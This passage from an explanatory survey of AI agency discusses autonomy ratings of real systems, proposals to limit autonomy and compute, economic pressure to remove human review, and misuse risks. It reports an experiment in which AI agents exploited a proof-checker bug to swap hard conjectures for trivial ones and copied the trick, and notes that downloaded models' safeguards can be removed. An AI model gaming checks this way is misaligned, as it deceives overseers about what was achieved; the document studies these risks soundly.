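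Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the claim also depends on the agent having a safe goal. Consistent behavior makes an agent with a harmful goal more effective at causing harm. They also use "control" to mean an agent's power over its surroundings, and more such control can leave other agents with less freedom.

### Profiles of real systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with more weight on physical surroundings than on simulated ones. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the system can handle. Their ratings for four systems are:

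| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The driverless car is less general than either language model but has the highest ratings for autonomy and efficacy. It can kill someone even though it has no abilities in chemistry or law. AlphaGo is narrower still and superhuman at its task, but its moves affect only a game. Limiting a system's breadth therefore improves safety more when its environment is also limited.

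The two language models have the same generality, but Claude's tools and stronger reasoning put it one level higher on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile can change greatly when developers add tools or memory, even if the model stays the same. They recommend reassessing systems regularly in each setting where people use them. Oversight should also increase with autonomy, from periodic reviews at level 1 to continuous monitoring and a way to override the system at level 4.

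None of the four scales measures how firmly a system holds its goals. A system could have a goal complexity of 4 whether it dropped a goal on request or resisted dropping it. At level 5 the system can also generate its own goals, so the top of the goal complexity scale combines what a system can do with what it pursues.

### Avoiding the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre proposes that nobody should build a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which Aguirre means competence at cognitive tasks. The least worrying systems are high in at most one of these properties. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems that are high in two are more useful but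 riskier, and need careful management.

Aguirre would enforce this partly through law. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, paying for any harm their systems cause even without negligence. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this rule. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop or use them.

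Governments would also cap the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. Aguirre considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But a fixed cap would become less restrictive as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these improvements cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year. If this continued for five years, developers under the same cap could get results that would take about 240 times as much computing power today.

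A cap on training is also a poor way to limit autonomy, because turning a trained model into an agent takes little extra training. A cap on running models would help more, because it would limit how many agents can work at once and how fast. The liability rule addresses autonomy most directly, but a court would have to decide how much autonomy is too much.

Aguirre also suggests combining several limited systems so that only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, with people in charge of it. The safeguards must then cover the whole system as well as its parts, as Carlsmith's automated chief executive shows. For any autonomous part, Aguirre wants a guarantee that gives the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already provide such figures for other safety-critical machines. It might be possible to prove some properties mathematically, such as a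 working off switch.

### Why people build agents anyway

Developers can easily turn a question-answering model into an agent by adding a scaffold, so whether general ability and goal pursuit stay separate depends largely on what developers and their customers want.

Shah answers that people have goals, so they will want AI that achieves them. In principle, only the person and the AI together need to be goal-directed. For example, a person could set a task each morning, and the AI could plan no further ahead than that evening. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, because a very powerful system could do a great deal in a day. But if the AI became much better than its user at making decisions, the user would do best to hand most of them over. Giving a system a goal is also one of the few known ways to get solutions that people would not have found, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its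 second game against Lee Sedol. Shah concludes that researchers should look for other designs with the same abilities.

Gwern made the economic case in an essay begun before GPT-3 showed how well a text predictor could imitate agents. As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. Dropping the review saves 10 per cent of the time. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the work takes about five minutes, but the review still takes an hour. Dropping the review now makes the job about 12 times faster.

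Reviewers may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, human judgement contributed a lot at first, but from about 2007 wins increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, even mouse slips. This argument for removing people is strongest where success is easy to measure, as in chess, and weaker where the reviewer's job is to notice that the system is pursuing the wrong thing.

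Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. For instance, a medical trial that checks its results as it goes can often stop after testing a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Gwern added that an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

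This last step holds for ideal systems, but it doesn't show that training will find the better agent. Gwern also counts a network's choice of which part of an image to process as a kind of action. A system can make such choices without regard to its effects on the world, so they are no reason to expect it to pursue goals there. Later events support the economic argument more clearly. Developers turned language models into agents because agents are useful.

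*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise explains that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because their users want it. Genewein and colleagues agree that one can separate ability from agency in theory, but they expect the most influential systems to combine the two. Human feedback is slow and expensive both during and after training, so developers have a reason to use less of it. With less feedback, the system relies more on its internal objectives, which increases the risk that it will pursue instrumental goals in unintended ways.

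Competition makes restraint harder. Genewein and colleagues describe a theory they credit to Allan Dafoe, that rivalry between states works like natural selection. States that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence, whether or not the technologies improve human welfare. If this is right, one country's ban on autonomous systems might only move their development elsewhere. But Genewein and colleagues also think serious accidents could turn the public against further progress and make it politically impossible even if it remained profitable.

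### How far current systems are agents

In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that AI's autonomy lagged behind its other abilities, though companies were working hard to change this. Autonomy has since advanced quickly. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also report that AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes.

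These examples show what the most advanced agents can do, but not what share of everyday AI use involves agents. That share would depend on how "agent" is defined, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf," which could include a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps. Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A customer-service program that always looks up an order, drafts a reply and sends it might be an agent by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's.

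Users are often unsure how much autonomy they are granting. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how much it would do. This is a problem for any strategy that relies on human approval, because people can't make a decision carefully if they don't know it is theirs to make.

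Groups of agents can also find ways around automatic checks. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference and tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the experiment concluded that the cheating could have been contained if the objectors had been able to penalise cheaters or call in a human.

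### Misuse of systems without goals

People can still use a system that has no goals of its own to cause harm. Aguirre points out that someone who wants a chemical weapon today needs the money to hire chemists and has to persuade them to do something clearly illegal and dangerous. An AI tool could provide the chemists' skill without their reluctance. Other people could use AI tools for fraud, fake images or propaganda tailored to each reader.

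The strategies in this section do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because they limit what a system does on its own initiative. BoMAI, for instance, would help design a weapon if its operator rewarded it for doing so. Requiring approval for each step doesn't help if the approver wants to do harm. Restricting a system to a narrow field helps only if that field is harmless.

Removing a system's goals may also remove a safeguard. Some of the agents at the simulated conference objected to cheating, and a tool that only answered questions would have had no reason to object. Its developers would need another way to make it refuse, such as a guardrail. That can work while the company runs the model on its own computers. Once the company publishes the model for anyone to download, users can usually remove the safeguards, so Aguirre favours strict limits on which models companies may release.

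Keeping a model private leaves its owners free to misuse it. A company or government with exclusive control of very capable and obedient tools could gain enormous power over everyone else. Aguirre therefore also proposes public and non-profit AI development, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of their providers'.
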